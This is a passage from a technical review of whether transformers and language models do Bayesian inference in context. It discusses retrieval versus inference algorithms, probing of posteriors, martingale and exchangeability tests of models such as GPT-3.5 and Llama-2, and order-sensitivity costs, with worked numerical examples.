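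Two of the algorithms use only the sequence. Unigram inference forecasts each symbol's overall frequency, and bigram inference uses (c + 1)/(N + k). The other two retrieve chains from the training list. Bigram retrieval gives chain n a weight proportional to

p_n × Π_j T_n(x_{j−1} → x_j)

where p_n is the chain's prior probability and T_n contains its transition probabilities. It then averages the chains' forecasts with these weights, which makes it the counterpart of dMMSE in regression. Unigram retrieval replaces each transition probability in the product with the long-run frequency of the symbol that occurred.

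To see how far the algorithms can differ, suppose the list contains only two equally likely chains. One repeats the current symbol 90% of the time and the other switches 90% of the time. After A B A B A A B A, the forecasts are:

| Algorithm | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|
| Unigram inference | 0.38 |
| Bigram inference | 0.67 |
| Unigram retrieval | 0.50 |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.90 |

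Unigram retrieval can't distinguish the two chains, because both spend half their time in each state. Bigram retrieval almost rules out the repeating chain, since six of the seven transitions switch states.

Park and colleagues describe retrieval and inference as Bayesian inference with different priors. This is right for the bigram versions, but unigram retrieval is not coherent Bayesian inference, because it uses transition probabilities to forecast the next token but not to update the chains' weights once that token arrives. If the next token in the example is B, Bayes' rule would raise the switching chain's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, but unigram retrieval leaves it at 0.5.

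The researchers used two behavioural tests to sort the networks. The first shuffled the tokens of a sequence, which preserves their frequencies but destroys the transitions between them, so it should hurt only a network that uses bigrams. The second gave the network sequences from a new chain and checked whether its forecasts were closer to the training chains than to the same number of random chains, as they should be if the network retrieves.

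The trained networks behaved as if they were using retrieval when the list of chains was short and inference when it was long. With a list of 64 chains, a network first followed unigram inference and then bigram inference. After about 1,000 training steps it began to drift towards bigram retrieval, and its forecasts for new chains got worse as it drifted. Wurgaft and colleagues later modelled this transient generalization.

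Park and colleagues also approximated each network's forecasts by a weighted average of the four algorithms. The fit was almost perfect. Weights fitted only on sequences from the training chains also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall during training, which is a better test than the fit itself. However, Park and colleagues fitted the weights separately at each stage of training, so the method describes the changes without explaining when they happen. The near-perfect fit also supports smoothing more than Edelman and colleagues' experiments do, because smoothing changes the forecasts noticeably in this setting. After 400 tokens in a ten-state chain, each state has occurred about 40 times, and a successor that followed half of those times gets a probability of 21/50, or 0.42, instead of 0.5. But the four algorithms did not include bigram inference without smoothing.

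Which algorithm the network uses depends on details that have little to do with Bayesian theory. When the researchers made the network four times wider, the number of chains needed for bigram inference to appear rose 16-fold, to 1,024. They suspect that a larger network can memorize the list more easily. With only two states, bigram inference hardly appeared even with 2,048 chains. Retrieval and inference may give nearly the same forecasts in that case, because two transition probabilities fully describe a chain and 2,048 chains lie only about 0.02 apart.

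There is less evidence from inside these networks. Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from neurons in the multilayer perceptrons during the retrieval phases, but not during the bigram inference phase. This fits the behavioural results well, since only retrieval uses the list of training chains. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. The reconstruction shows that the information is present, but it doesn't test whether the network's predictions depend on it.

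### Tasks where memorization is impossible

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, a preprint revised in May 2026, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) make stronger claims about Bayesian inference in transformers. They describe "Bayesian wind tunnels", which are tasks that have a formula for the exact posterior and too many possibilities for a network to memorize. They trained transformers with about 2.7 million parameters on two of these tasks and measured how far the models' forecasts were from those given by the formula.

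The first task uses a random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The network sees the pairs one at a time and must predict the output for each new input. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible matchings and only 100,000 training examples, so a test matching is almost certainly new. After 17 pairs, three outputs remain, so each should get a probability of 1/3. On new inputs, the average KL divergence between the exact answer and the network's predictions was 0.0008 nats.

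The agreement is excellent, but the Bayesian answer is also very easy to compute. A program can cross off the outputs it has seen and divide the probability equally among the rest, without considering any of the 2.4 × 10^18 complete matchings. An attention head could cross off earlier outputs by finding them and lowering their probability, much as an induction head finds earlier tokens and raises theirs. A model could therefore use this shortcut even if it can't memorize the matchings.

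The second task, which uses hidden Markov models with five hidden states and five symbols, requires a more complicated calculation. The Bayesian tracks a probability for every hidden state, and updates these probabilities in two stages when a symbol o arrives:

new belief in s ∝ (chance that s emits o) × Σ_{s′} (chance of moving from s′ to s) × (old belief in s′)

Suppose there are only two states, and the old belief is 0.5 in each. If both states persist with probability 0.9, the sum leaves the belief at 0.5. A symbol that the first state emits with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2 then raises the belief in the first to 0.8. At the next step, the chance of a change of state first lowers that belief to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the same symbol again raises it to 0.92. Counting symbols is not enough here, because recent symbols are stronger evidence about the current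 state than old ones.

The transformer's average KL divergence from the exact answer was 0.00011 nats. Agarwal and colleagues also report an average total variation distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, of 0.018. The two figures can't both be right if they are averages over the same forecasts. Pinsker's inequality implies that a distance of 0.018 requires an average KL divergence of at least 0.00065 nats, or 0.00016 if the researchers omitted the usual factor of one half from the distance. The transformer's forecasts are close to the exact answer whichever figure is wrong.

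The task setup matters more. Every sequence begins with a header that contains the transition and emission probabilities, so the network only has to infer the current state of the process, not learn the process from the symbols. The paper is also inconsistent about what the network outputs. One passage describes forecasts of the next symbol, and another describes training the network to output the probabilities of the hidden states. If the second description is correct, the network was trained explicitly to produce the posterior, and the results don't show that ordinary next-token prediction leads a network to compute one.

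Agarwal and colleagues are careful to say that their claim concerns the input-output function that the transformer computes, which makes it a matching claim. But they also describe the results as evidence of exact Bayesian inference inside the network, relying on comparisons between architectures and on the geometry of the activations.

### What different architectures can do

For the comparison, Agarwal and colleagues divide Bayesian prediction into three operations. They tested transformers against LSTMs, plain multilayer perceptrons and Mamba, a recurrent network that chooses what to keep in memory according to the input. They classify the architectures as follows:

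| Operation | Transformer | Mamba | LSTM | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up evidence about something fixed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Track a hidden state that changes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Look up an earlier item by its content | Yes | Partly | No | No |

The last row shows accuracy on a recall task in which the network was given 16 pairs and then had to name the partner of one item. The transformer got 100% right, Mamba 97.8% and the LSTM 0.5%. Picking one of the 16 partners at random would be right about 6% of the time, so the LSTM had not even learned to choose from among them.

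The researchers present this classification as a structural theorem about the architectures, but experiments on trained networks can't prove a theorem. When an LSTM fails, a solution might still exist that the training run did not find. Their verdict on LSTMs is also hard to apply to other tasks with hidden Markov models, since LSTMs learned in context better than transformers on the GINC data of Xie and colleagues. The results don't contradict each other, because the network could store all five GINC concepts in its weights, while here it has to read a new process from the header each time. They show that the best architecture depends on what a task requires the network to store and look up.

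Agarwal and colleagues argue that attention finds relevant information by its content, and the recall task supports this. The role of the feed-forward layers is harder to establish from this comparison. A plain multilayer perceptron fails on every task, but inside a transformer it receives information that attention has already gathered. Other studies suggest that its role varies. Edelman and colleagues' networks needed no multilayer perceptron to count transitions, Park and colleagues found memorized chains in their multilayer perceptrons, and Kang and colleagues' construction uses one to turn a mean and a variance into probabilities.

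In one of the geometric results, value vectors lie along a low-dimensional surface, ordered by the entropy of the posterior. The network could be representing its own uncertainty, but in the matching task it could also be representing the number of pairs seen so far, which completely determines the entropy. With 20 outputs, the entropy is log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits before the first pair, log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits after ten pairs and 1 bit after 18. The geometric results describe the activations without changing them, so they can't show which of the two quantities the network uses.

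### A belief about a hidden common cause

In the September 2026 preprint *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke went further and changed the activations. Each training sequence consists of groups of three tokens. One token shows the value of a cause, plus or minus, and the other two show the values of its two effects. The three appear in random order. The cause is plus half the time, and each effect matches the cause with probability p. There are three sets of symbols, called contexts, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

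If p is 0.8 and the first token shows one effect as plus, the probability that the cause is plus is 0.8. A second plus raises it to

0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

while a minus returns it to 0.5. In log-odds, each plus adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and each minus subtracts the same amount.

The researchers trained 45 very small transformers, each with two layers and 4,051 parameters. In one context, they deliberately excluded from the loss any predictions of the cause after both effects, so a network could get these right only by applying what it had learned in the other contexts. On these predictions, the KL divergence from the Bayesian answers was about ten times as high as it was overall, but still much lower than for a random baseline.

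The forecasts also followed the causal structure. Once the cause is known, the value of one effect should not change the forecast for the other, and in the networks it made almost no difference. Changing the value of the cause should change the forecast for an effect by 0.60 on average, and the actual change was 0.56.

Mohammadpour and Franke traced the belief about the cause through three steps in the network. The token embeddings, the initial vectors that identify each token, already encode whether a token stands for a cause or an effect and whether its value is plus or minus. Attention then combines these into a direction in the residual stream that indicates which value of the cause the evidence favours. Finally, layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position to a standard size, turns this into an approximate posterior.

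Because attention takes an average, one plus and two pluses can produce the same result, although the posterior is 0.8 after one and 0.94 after two. The statistical induction head loses the number of observations in the same way. Layer normalization rescales the vector by dividing by its overall size, so the strength of the belief can depend on what else the vector contains. According to Mohammadpour and Franke, the networks use this step to count the observed variables.

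The researchers then altered the network's internal representations and checked its forecasts. These changes affected the joint distribution of the variables as Bayes' rule predicts. This is the best evidence among these studies that a network uses a representation of a belief, because altering a representation it did not use would not have this effect.

The study's task is still quite different from in-context learning with a food-and-colour prompt. The value of p for each set of symbols stayed fixed throughout training, so the network could store it in its weights. The prompt provides evidence only about the cause's current value, and this evidence comes from at most two effects.

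The same distinction applies to the work on belief-state geometry that Shai and colleagues began in 2024. A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of a process, given the tokens so far. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and researchers look for the corresponding arrangement of points in the residual stream. These beliefs are about states that change within a sequence while the rules of the process stay fixed, whereas a posterior over tasks is about the rules themselves. Mohammadpour and Franke also point out that earlier studies of this kind analysed cases from the training data and did not always intervene on the representations to test them.

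### What it means to find a posterior with a probe

A probe can find a posterior that a network never uses. Suppose a researcher examines the two-counter coin program and looks for the posterior that belongs to the bag of fair and biased coins. After h heads and t tails, the log-odds that the coin is biased are

h × ln(0.75/0.5) + t × ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.41h − 0.69t

This is a weighted sum of the two counters, so even a linear probe would recover it exactly. After three heads and a tail, the probe would give the correct 63%. Yet the program contains no hypothesis about biased coins, and its forecasts match a different prior.

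This example suits a linear probe because the posterior is linear in the counts, which many posteriors are not. A more powerful probe could compute those too, but then the probe, not the network, might be doing the calculation. With either probe, successful decoding shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the posterior, which is true of any network that has kept the relevant counts.

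Intervention is better evidence, but it can't by itself show whether a program uses counts or a posterior. If a researcher changes the program's counters from three heads and one tail to one head and three tails, the forecast falls from 2/3 to 1/3, as it would if the program had updated a posterior. An experiment that distinguishes the two needs cases with the same counts but different posteriors.

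In the common-cause study, each plus adds one to the count in every context, but it should add 0.85 to the log-odds when p is 0.7, 1.39 when p is 0.8 and 2.20 when p is 0.9. In the trained networks, the embeddings of plus and minus were closest together when p was 0.7 and furthest apart when it was 0.9. The networks therefore seem to store the strength of each piece of evidence, as well as its direction, before attention combines them. Counting alone would not require this. The result covers only three values of p in a network with a residual stream 16 numbers wide, and no comparable test exists for the transition counts in Edelman and colleagues' circuit.

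## Martingale and exchangeability tests of language models

Nobody can state the prior of a language model trained on web text, so researchers can't calculate the exact Bayesian forecast for it. Martingale and exchangeability tests avoid this problem by checking constraints that hold for every prior in a family. They address only the coherence claim, and only for a Bayesian who treats the order of the observations as irrelevant.

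### The two properties

Write Z₁, Z₂, … for a series of observations, such as coin tosses, and p for the probabilities that a forecaster assigns to them. The forecaster is exchangeable if, for every length ℓ and every reordering σ of the positions 1 to ℓ,

p(Z₁ = z₁, …, Z_ℓ = z_ℓ) = p(Z₁ = z_σ(1), …, Z_ℓ = z_σ(ℓ))

It has the martingale property if, for all n and k and every possible value z,

p(Z_{n+1} = z | z₁, …, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | z₁, …, z_n)

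A language model's forecast for the next observation gives the left-hand side directly. To estimate the right-hand side, a researcher has the model generate the k − 1 observations in between, records its forecast for the observation that follows them, and averages these forecasts over many repetitions.

Under de Finetti's theorem, a forecaster of an endless series is exchangeable exactly when its probabilities are those of a Bayesian who believes that one fixed but unknown rule produces every observation independently. For coin tosses, the rule is the coin's bias, and the Bayesian has a prior over biases. The theorem requires an endless series. If someone draws both balls from an urn holding one red and one black, the two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But the colors never match, whereas under any prior over fixed biases two draws have at least an even chance of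 matching.

Exchangeability implies the martingale property. Swapping observations n+1 and n+k leaves the probability of the whole series unchanged, so the two must have the same distribution given the same past. The martingale property does not imply exchangeability. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, cite a theorem that splits exchangeability into two conditions, which must hold at every point in the series. The next forecast must not depend on the order of past observations, and the next two observations must have the same joint probability in either order.

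For coin tosses, the second condition is the same as the martingale property. The chance that the next toss lands heads is p(HH) + p(HT), and the chance that the toss after it lands heads is p(HH) + p(TH). These are equal only if p(HT) = p(TH). A martingale test on coin tosses therefore does not check the first condition.

### Three forecasters that separate the properties

Suppose three forecasters see three heads and then a tail. The first is the Bayesian with a uniform prior. The second takes the first's forecast, squares the odds and converts them back to a probability. The third is the error-correcting program that starts at one half and moves its forecast by a fifth of the error after each toss, so its forecast is an exponentially weighted average of the tosses.

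| Forecaster | Forecast of heads after HHHT | Average forecast after one imputed toss | Forecast of heads after THHH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-prior Bayesian | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Squared odds | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Exponentially weighted average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The squared-odds forecaster turns odds of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Another head would raise the Bayesian odds to 5 to 2, which the forecaster squares to 25 to 4, or 0.86. Another tail would lower them to 4 to 3, which it squares to 16 to 9, or 0.64. Weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, the average next forecast is 0.82. This is higher than the current 0.80 because the forecaster predicts more heads than the evidence supports and then treats those predictions as data. Falck and colleagues call such a change an "introspective hallucination", because the model's forecasts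 shift on average when it queries itself, without any new data.

The second and third forecasters each fail only one of the two conditions, so a researcher needs both tests to find both faults. Shuffling the observed tosses would not reveal the fault in the squared-odds forecaster, because it uses only the counts, and imputing tosses would not reveal the fault in the weighted average.

### How Falck and colleagues tested language models

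Falck and colleagues motivate the martingale test with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company deciding whether to stop the trial early could use a language model to generate the other 50 records, and continue the trial if the drug looks effective enough in the completed data. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates records, its prediction for a given patient depends on how many other records it generates first.

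Their experiments used three kinds of artificial data:

- Coin tosses, coded as 0 and 1, with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for a 1.
- Numbers from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of −1, 0 or 1 and a variance of 1.
- Patient records in words, each giving the presence or absence of fever and of a disease. Half the patients had a fever, and the disease had a probability of 0.7 in those with a fever and 0.3 in the rest.

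Every prompt began with a description of the data. For coins, it stated that the tosses were independent and identically distributed, with an unknown probability of a 1. The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, a small and a large version of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though some omitted GPT-4 because of cost and access limits.

The coin and Gaussian prompts contained n = 20, 50 or 100 observations. Each model continued them 200 times, producing sample paths of length m = n/2 or 2n. For the patient records, the researchers used 80 paths, each half as long as the observed data. They defined three statistics for a set of J paths.

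The first compares the two halves of a path:

T₁ = (2/Jm) Σ_j Σ_i [g(z_{n+i}) − g(z_{n+i+m/2})]

The inner sum runs over the first half of path j. For coins, g leaves the value unchanged, so T₁ is the frequency of 1s in the first half minus their frequency in the second. For Gaussian data, the researchers also used g(z) = z², which can detect changes in spread. If the martingale property holds, T₁ averages zero.

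The second compares pairs of observations at different distances:

T₂ = (1/Jm) Σ_j Σ_i (z_{n+i+1} − z_{n+i+k}) z_{n+i}

For coins, T₂ measures whether a 1 is more likely immediately after another 1 than k tosses after it, and it should also average zero. Forecasts for pairs of tosses show the spread of the posterior, which a single forecast doesn't. After three heads and a tail, the uniform-prior Bayesian gives two further heads a probability of 2/3 × 5/7, or 10/21. This is the posterior average of θ², so subtracting (2/3)² gives the posterior variance, 0.032. For the bag of fair and biased coins, the same calculation gives 0.015. The two priors therefore give almost the same forecast for the next toss, but the variance is about twice as large under the uniform prior. If T₂ is far from zero, the calculated variance depends on which pair of tosses a researcher uses, so the model has no consistent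 posterior spread.

The third statistic measures that spread more directly. From each path alone, the researchers estimated the coin's bias θ, then took the distance between the upper and lower quartiles of these estimates:

T₃ = Q₀.₇₅(θ̂) − Q₀.₂₅(θ̂)

With a longer prompt, a Bayesian should be more certain about the bias, and the paths should agree more. If m grows in proportion to n, T₃ should shrink roughly as 1/√n, falling by a little more than half between 20 and 100 observations.

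The third statistic can detect the exponentially weighted average, which passes the martingale test. If that program runs long enough on its own imputed tosses, its forecast always ends at 0 or 1, the only values at which its steps shrink to zero. Starting from 0.60, it ends at 1 in 60% of runs. Its long paths therefore look like those of someone who believes the coin lands either always heads or always tails, and more observations don't make these paths agree.

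For T₁ and T₂, the researchers applied the same procedure to a Bayesian reference and checked whether the language model's value fell inside the reference's 95% interval. For coins, the reference had a uniform prior, but the choice of prior hardly mattered with 50 observed tosses. In the setting they report, a prior equivalent to ten extra tails changed the interval by about 0.0001.

### Allowing for accumulated error

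Transformers have no built-in invariance to order, so Falck and colleagues did not expect language models to satisfy the martingale property exactly. Small errors also accumulate along a path of generated observations. If each observation has a probability p of departing from Bayesian prediction, a path of length m contains at least one departure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p at 1%, this would happen in 22% of paths with 25 observations and 63% of those with 100. The researchers therefore kept most paths short and removed those with unusually high or low averages.

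They also worked out how large a violation must be to matter in practice. The posterior variance is of order 1/n, so it is meaningful only if the error in the pair calculation is much smaller than that. Some of their plots show a tolerance of 0.1/n, which is 0.002 for 50 observations. A failure on short paths is therefore stronger evidence against coherent prediction than a failure on long ones, where a model with nearly coherent single forecasts might still fail.

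### What the models did

On coin tosses, most models passed with 50 observations and paths of 25 tosses. T₁ and T₂ were generally inside the reference intervals, and the main exception was GPT-4 when the probability of a 1 was 0.3 or 0.5. Failures were more common with paths of 100. For models outside the GPT family, tested with 100 observations and paths of 1,000, the violations were larger still, and the forecasts kept drifting towards 1. Random errors in either direction would tend to cancel across 200 paths, so this drift looks like a systematic error that each generated toss reinforces.

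The Gaussian data were harder. With a mean of −1, 100 observations and paths of length 50, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. With a mean of 0, the models often appeared to pass on short paths. Some of the difficulty may arise because a language model writes a number such as −1.3 as several tokens and has to learn how those tokens depend on one another.

GPT-3.5 passed the martingale test at a mean of −1, but it drew its numbers from too narrow a distribution. Their variance was 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.74, although the prompt stated that the variance was 1. A Bayesian who accepted that statement would have a predictive variance of at least 1, because uncertainty about the mean can only add to it. A model's predictions can therefore be coherent enough to pass the test and still differ from those of a Bayesian who accepts the prompt.

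On the patient records, both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, deviated from the Bayesian reference. The researchers ran T₁ and T₂ separately for patients with and without a fever, since each group is effectively a separate series of coin tosses.

They measured T₃ only for fair coins and short paths, the one setting in which all the models they compared roughly satisfied the martingale property. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, the spread between paths shrank more slowly than it should have. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when the prompt was short, and no ordinary prior explains both faults. A strong prior near one half could make its paths agree too closely at first, but the spread would then stay small as the data grew, and GPT-3.5's spread was too large. Mistral-7B and the large GPT-3 came closer to the reference, although individual runs of GPT-3 still departed from it.

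The argument from next-token training implies that a model trained on coin tosses should become more Bayesian. Falck and colleagues checked this with the small GPT-3, which had failed even on short sequences of tosses. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 series of tosses, each with a bias drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The model improved but still failed some of the tests.

### Instruction tuning as a possible cause

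GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst in these tests. They were also the only models with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow users' requests. Falck and colleagues suggest that this training made them less Bayesian. This is plausible because instruction tuning doesn't simply reward accurate next-token probabilities for ordinary text, so the argument for posterior predictions no longer applies to the tuned model.

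But the evidence for it is weak. The closest comparison is between GPT-3.5 and the large GPT-3, which are similar but not the same model before and after tuning. The researchers also had to prompt GPT-4 differently. Its interface separated the user's text from the model's, so they requested one observation at a time and moved each into the user's part of the prompt. Instruction tuning can't be the only cause of the failures, since models without it failed on long coin paths and on Gaussian data, where GPT-3.5 did better than they did in the main test.

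All six models date from 2023 or earlier, so the pass and failure rates do not describe current models. Jayasekera and colleagues used the newer Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, but they tried to make forecasts coherent rather than repeat these tests. They averaged each forecast over shuffled versions of the prompt to approximate the first condition for exchangeability. For the second, they discarded imputed examples that changed the average forecast too much. On a simple classification task, averaging over shuffled prompts reduced the effect of an imputed example on the forecast. This is not evidence that the models' single forecasts were coherent, because the improvement came from averaging.

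### What a failed test refutes

A model that fails a martingale test could still be behaving like a Bayesian, but not one whose hypotheses are all fixed rules that produce independent observations. Someone who suspects that a coin is wearing down in a way that favours heads should give heads a higher probability on toss 100 than on toss 51, which violates the martingale property without any mistake in updating. Language models learn from text, where order matters nearly everywhere, so a good predictor of text might well expect a list of numbers to drift.

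Xie and colleagues' theory, in which documents come from hidden Markov models, also lacks exchangeability. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the theory's other assumptions make its predictions close to those of an exchangeable model.

If every possible hypothesis were allowed, any forecaster would pass the test, even the squared-odds one. After four tosses, it gave heads a probability of 0.80 on the fifth toss and, implicitly, 0.82 on the sixth, so imputing the fifth toss doesn't change the forecast for the sixth on average. A forecaster can fail only because the test assumes that the fifth and sixth tosses should get the same forecast, which is the kind of restriction on hypotheses that the unknown-prior objection calls for.

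The prompts in these experiments support that assumption, since they described the data as independent and identically distributed. A Bayesian who fully trusted the description would treat the order as irrelevant. A predictor of text might not trust it fully, because the same description could precede tosses that a person made up. Falck and colleagues suggest something similar to explain the long paths. They suppose that a model tracks several possible tasks, such as predicting independent data or taking part in a conversation, and updates its beliefs about them with every sample.

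Their results therefore falsify the Bayesian hypothesis they state, which concerns exchangeable data, but do not rule out a Bayesian account of in-context learning as a whole. The narrower conclusion still matters for practical uses such as completing a drug trial. The order of patients is irrelevant there, so a model that predicts as if the data drift will give a bad answer, even if some unusual prior justifies that answer.

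### What a passed test leaves open

A program that always forecasts 0.5 passes both conditions for exchangeability, because it makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian who is certain that the coin is fair. It is also hard to detect with the third statistic. The paths get longer as the prompt does, and estimates from longer paths agree more closely even if the program ignores the prompt. For a fair coin with paths half as long as the prompt, the spread of its estimates would shrink at the same rate as for a Bayesian with a uniform prior, and would be only about 18% narrower. Comparing the forecasts with the observed frequencies would expose the program, but that would be a test of matching.

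The martingale tests also leave the effects of prompt order mostly unexamined. For T₁ and T₂, the researchers shuffled the observed data for every path so that they could summarise each setting with one number. Shuffling is reasonable for detecting drift, but it averages over the differences that a test of order effects would measure.

No test of this kind can support the computation claim either, because the two-counter program generates the same paths as a program that stores a full posterior.

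### Checking whether the implied model suits the task

Even a perfectly coherent forecaster can have a prior that suits the task badly. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, propose a way to detect this from generated data. They assume that the model's predictions are exchangeable, at least approximately, and adapt a standard statistical check that compares real data with data simulated from a fitted model. Their procedure for a language model is as follows:

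1. The model receives n real examples of a task and generates more. The completed set stands in for one hypothesis drawn from the posterior, because enough data from a hypothesis would identify it.
2. With this set as its prompt, the model generates n new examples. The researchers calculate the average negative log-probability per token that the model assigns to them, which is higher for more surprising text.
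3. They calculate the same average for real examples that were not in the prompt.
4. They repeat the procedure and record how often the generated examples are at least as surprising as the real ones. This fraction is the "generative predictive p-value".

A low value means that the model assigns lower probability to the real examples than to its own output, which suggests that its implied hypotheses fit the task poorly. Jesson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this value equals the standard Bayesian p-value if the series generated in the first step is infinitely long.

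The researchers tested the procedure on four language tasks with Llama-2-7B. The model was much better than guessing at classifying the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news stories. It was barely better than guessing at judging whether two medical questions meant the same thing and whether one sentence followed from another. With between 4 and 64 examples in the prompt, the p-value distinguished the first two tasks from the last two better than chance at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.5. Each p-value used 20 repetitions and only ten extra generated examples, whereas the proof uses an infinite series, and the researchers leave the resulting error to future work. A version that requires less computation because it skips the first step also generally worked, except with few examples and a strict threshold.

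These results support using the method to predict poor performance. They are not evidence that Llama-2-7B is Bayesian, because unusually surprising data would suggest poor performance from any generative model, whether or not it is coherent.

A high p-value can also mislead. Suppose a Bayesian with the bag of fair and biased coins sees ten heads in a row, and the next 20 tosses are heads too. Thirty heads in a row are unlikely with any coin in the bag. But for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, all heads is the most probable single series, so it has the lowest possible surprise. Every simulated series is at least as surprising, so the p-value is 1. A different measure, such as the number of heads, would reveal the problem, so the result of the check depends on which measure the researcher chooses.

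### Recovering a posterior from generated data

Sample paths can also show which prior and posterior a model's predictions imply, without a researcher guessing a prior first. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) does this for small transformers with a method called predictive Monte Carlo. A "Bayes-filtered" transformer is one trained on series that come from a hidden task drawn from a prior.

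The researchers have the transformer extend a prompt with many long, separate continuations, then estimate the hidden task from each completed series, using the frequency of 1s for a coin or a least-squares fit for regression. These estimates are approximate samples from the posterior that the transformer's predictions imply, or from the prior if the prompt is empty. In one experiment, the researchers trained a transformer on coin flips with a uniform prior on θ, the probability of a 1, and gave it 5 ones and 27 zeros. The estimates closely followed the exact posterior, which is proportional to θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷. With an empty prompt, they followed the uniform prior.

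Aswadi and colleagues argue that comparing predictions alone is fragile, because different posteriors can have the same mean. In one of their examples, two priors for a regression with two weights each give a posterior mean of 0.5 for both weights. One posterior has a single peak, while the other has two, each corresponding to a separate explanation of the data. The two posteriors give the same point predictions, but for some inputs the first produces a predictive distribution with one peak and the second produces one with two.

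They then returned to whether small transformers follow a prior over the listed training tasks or the broader distribution the tasks were drawn from, using urns, linear regression and Markov chains. With lists of four or eight tasks, the recovered priors matched the lists, though less clearly for Markov chains. As the lists grew, the recovered posteriors moved towards those of the broader prior. With lists of intermediate length, the posteriors moved towards those of the broader prior early in training and later moved back towards those of the list. The task-diversity threshold and transient generalization therefore don't appear only in average predictions. For urns with 16 draws in the prompt, the threshold appeared in the recovered posteriors but not in the next-draw predictions.

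Markov chains require a weaker form of exchangeability because the order of their symbols matters. Two series must have equal probability if they start with the same symbol and contain the same transitions the same number of times, as A B A B A A B A and A A B A B A B A do. In 1980, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem that connects forecasts that meet this condition to a prior over transition probabilities, provided that every symbol keeps recurring. Coherence tests therefore need not assume that order is irrelevant, but whoever designs them has to specify which features of the order count.

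The method requires the trained network's predictions to be exchangeable, or to become so as the series gets longer. When a regression transformer trained on eight tasks received a prompt from a new task, the recovered posterior matched neither the prior over those eight tasks nor the broader prior. The transformer may have followed some third posterior, or its continuations may have violated exchangeability, in which case the estimates were not samples from a posterior. Aswadi and colleagues say they don't know which explanation is right. Other researchers have tried to verify such conditions for TabPFN, a larger prior-data fitted network for tables, but their results have been inconclusive because the tests need so many samples.

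Aswadi and colleagues also interpret the coin result as a sign that the transformer encodes its training prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. The two-counter program would produce the same estimates, so the result supports this interpretation only as a description of the transformer's predictions. The method effectively compares predictions over many possible continuations of a prompt instead of one next step. This makes it a more demanding test of whether the predictions match Bayesian inference, but it does not examine the network's internal computation.

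We don't know whether predictive Monte Carlo would work on language models. The drift that Falck and colleagues found on long coin paths is a reason for doubt, because the method needs long continuations to estimate the hidden task accurately. Jayasekera and colleagues had a related problem when they fitted explicit Bayesian models to a language model's prompt together with examples the language model had generated. The estimated uncertainty depended heavily on which Bayesian model they fitted, and the estimated total uncertainty did not match the uncertainty in the language model's own forecasts.

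## How far order effects take language models from a Bayesian reference

A model that fails an exchangeability test is not an exact Bayesian of the usual kind, but the test doesn't measure how much worse the model's forecasts are as a result. Reordering the prompt might move a forecast by a hundredth of a percentage point or by thirty points, and the model fails the test either way. Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, argue that a language model can be close to Bayes-optimal when averaged over prompt orders while departing from the optimum in any particular order. A companion preprint, posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, develops this into a reply to the martingale critique, with measurements on coin tosses, regression and exam questions.

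### The cost of using one order

Let b be the Bayesian forecast, which is the same for every order of the prompt, and let q_π be the model's forecast when the prompt has order π. The model's expected excess loss in that order is KL(b ‖ q_π). Now let q̄ be the average of the model's forecasts over all orders. Averaging the excess loss over orders, then adding and subtracting log q̄, gives

E_π KL(b ‖ q_π) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + Σ_y b(y) [log q̄(y) − E_π log q_π(y)]

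The KL divergence on the right is the error that remains after averaging the forecasts. The sum is the order cost, the extra loss from using one order instead of the average. It can't be negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

Suppose the Bayesian forecast of heads is 2/3, and a model forecasts 0.5 with one prompt order and 0.8 with another. The excess losses are 0.082 and 0.070 bits, with a mean of 0.076. The average forecast, 0.65, has an excess loss of only 0.001 bits. The other 0.075 bits come from the order effect, so averaging the forecasts from both orders would remove almost all of this model's error.

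Once someone has chosen a reference, the identity shows where the loss comes from. It holds for any forecaster and any b, so it can't show that a model is Bayesian.

Chlon and colleagues argue that, because next-token training minimises the expected loss over orders, a model can do well on average and still be sensitive to order. But the training loss averages the losses on individual orders, so it includes all of the extra loss from order sensitivity. If order is irrelevant to the data, the best predictor has none of this extra loss, so any order sensitivity is a shortfall from the optimum like any other. Chlon and colleagues also prove that a network could reach the optimum by running the same model on every order and averaging the outputs, and they point out that a standard transformer doesn't do this.

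### Coin tosses in two language models

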